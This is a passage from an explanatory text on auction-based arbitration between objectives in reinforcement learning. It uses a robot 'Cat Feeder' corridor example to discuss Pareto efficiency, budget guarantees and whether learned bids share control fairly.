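A Pareto-efficient outcome may not have the largest total. Even if one player represented all three cats on the right of the corridor, gaining 6 on the left and gaining 12 on the right would both be Pareto-efficient, since each is best for one player. The player with more money would win the auction. Some division of the budget leads to the largest total, but a designer has to know both players' values to find it.

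The players also have to know each other's values, but companies working separately do not know them. Meir and colleagues assume that a player equally satisfied with two outcomes picks the one the other player prefers. Without this assumption, they note, even a single decision between two endpoints can have an inefficient result. For example, the blue tender was equally satisfied with c and d, so it could move to c even though only d also met red's objective.

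Almagor and colleagues object more broadly to relying on equilibria, because agents have to know their rivals' objectives and it is unclear how they would come to play an equilibrium without a coordinator. Strategies designed for the worst case require neither this knowledge nor a coordinator. When two agents both use them, they can earn much more than the strategies guarantee, but the outcome may not be efficient.

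Meir and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for three or more players, but suspect it does not. The corridor has four policies, so even an auction with budgets would have no proven protection against free riding there.

### Whether auctions share control fairly

Sharing control fairly can reduce the total return. If the robot faces the original corridor ten times and always turns right, it earns 120, but the cat on the left never eats. If it alternates, it earns 90, and every cat eats half the time. Under the auction with learned bids, the robot would turn left every time if the policies bid in proportion to their gains. It would earn 60, and the three cats on the right would never eat.

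Budgets give each player some protection. Meir and colleagues prove that if every run has the same number of decisions, each between two options, a player with a given share of the budget gets an outcome it likes at least as much as that share of all the outcomes. Suppose a player has half the money and aims for any of its nine favourite outcomes out of 16. It likes each of these nine at least as much as eight of the 16. If coin tosses replaced the auctions and a rival tried to stop the player, all 16 outcomes would be equally likely, so the player would fail with probability 7/16. This probability is also the player's threshold budget, and the player's half of the money exceeds it, so the player can get one of the nine.

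The player can therefore secure such an outcome whatever its rival does, even without knowing the rival's values. The guarantee depends only on how the player ranks the outcomes, so multiplying its rewards by ten would not change it. But a ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another, and the result covers only two players.

The evidence is much weaker for learned bids. Shabadi and Mallik observed that their auctions treated all objectives fairly, while monolithic policies tended to focus on one or a few. They support this with charts of how many steps each policy controlled, but do not calculate a measure of fairness and leave open whether the observation generalizes.

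We should also expect each policy in Cat Feeder to control the robot for about the same time over many runs, because the policies are all copies of one network and their cats have the same rewards and deadlines. Random control would divide the steps just as evenly, and it did poorly. Even when the policies have equal shares of control overall, cats in some positions can be fed less often than others. A more informative test would compare how often isolated and clustered cats miss their food.
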